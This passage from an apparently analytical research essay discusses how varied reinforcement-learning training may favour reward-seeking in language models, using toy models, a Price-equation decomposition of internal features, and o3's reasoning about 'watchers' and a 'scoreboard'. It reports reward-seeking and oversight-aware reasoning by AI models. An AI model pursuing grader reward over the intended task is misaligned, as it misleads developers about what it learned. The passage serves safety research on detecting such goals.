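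More varied training should therefore favor reward-seeking. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start of training, the more environments are needed for it to become dominant. In the post's simulations, this number roughly follows a power law. The prediction that varied training favors reward-seeking assumes that reasoning about reward earns more reward on average than direct skills do and carries over to other environments at least as well. As a commenter pointed out, arithmetic also works in many environments but has nothing to do with seeking reward. So varied training should favor general strategies of all kinds, including many that are desirable.

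Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, with coauthors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, turns these ideas into a formal framework for measuring what makes a trait more common during training. The framework is meant to help researchers test, in shared terms, arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives some evidence that simple formulas of this type work on real models. Its formula multiplies a behavior's frequency before reinforcement learning by its average advantage. A behavior in 10% of answers with an advantage of 0.5 therefore grows faster at first than one in 1% of answers with an advantage of 2. Across 318 training runs, the two quantities together predicted changes in behavior better than initial frequency alone.

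### Do the toy models assume fixed features?

The models of Geodesic and *Physics of RL* in effect assume fixed features. Their lists of strategies are complete before training starts, and a strategy with probability zero stays at zero. In *Physics of RL*, a fixed table of similarities determines how much practice in one environment carries over to another. This table plays the same role as the constant kernel in the policy-gradient formula for CoinRun. Training can make the model better at each approach, but it can't make two environments more similar. These models explain how reinforcement learning could produce a reward-seeker without new features, but they can't be evidence that it happens this way, because they leave out the possibility that training creates new features.

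*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows how to account for the alternative using the Price equation, which biologists use to split the change in a population's average trait into two terms. The selection term measures the change from individuals with the trait becoming more common, and the transmission term measures how the trait itself changes from parent to offspring. For a language model, the individuals are responses, and a trait can be how strongly a given internal feature is active on a response.

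Suppose a feature has activation 1 on response A and 0 on response B, and the model gives both equally often. If training raises the share of A to 60%, the average activation rises from 0.5 to 0.6 by selection alone. If training also changes the hidden units so that the feature's activation on A becomes 1.2, transmission adds another 0.12. In perfectly lazy training, the transmission term would be zero because the features are frozen.

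The paper tracks features of this kind while a model learns grade-school math with GRPO. In one 20-step test, the researchers kept the feature scores of each response fixed, so any change had to come from selection. Features that correlated with correct answers at the start tended to become more common, but this initial correlation did not determine by how much. The equation also accurately accounted for changes in the features' average activation. It can include features that change, but only those someone has already chosen to track, so it would miss a feature that training created from nothing.

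### Old concepts with new uses

The simplest explanation of reward-seeking in o3 is that reinforcement learning led the model to use a concept it already had in a new way. Text from the internet is full of exams, judges and people who work for a score, so a model that predicts it well probably has features for what an evaluator wants. Reinforcement learning could connect these features more strongly to the model's choices. The laziness measurements make this plausible, since such a connection needs only small weight changes. The stronger connection would be enough to give the model a represented goal, as with lazy fine-tuning.

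During the o3 training run, the model also increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" to mean oversight outside the scenario it was in, which they had rarely meant in its earlier reasoning. It may have formed a new concept of being graded, more specific than the one people usually write about, or it may have attached unusual words to a concept it already had. We can't tell which from the text of its reasoning.

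Researchers could test whether reinforcement learning reused an existing feature by comparing the same model before and after training. They would look for a direction in the earlier model's activations that encodes what the grader rewards, then change the later model's activations along that direction. If this redirected the later model's behavior, training would have reused the feature. If only a direction found in the later model worked, training would probably have built the feature or substantially reshaped it.

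Whether reinforcement learning builds new features affects when developers should look for unwanted goals. If it mostly reuses existing features, they can list possible goals before reinforcement learning starts, measure how common each one is and estimate how much reward it would earn. If long runs also build new features, the list will be incomplete, and developers will have to keep examining the model's internals throughout.
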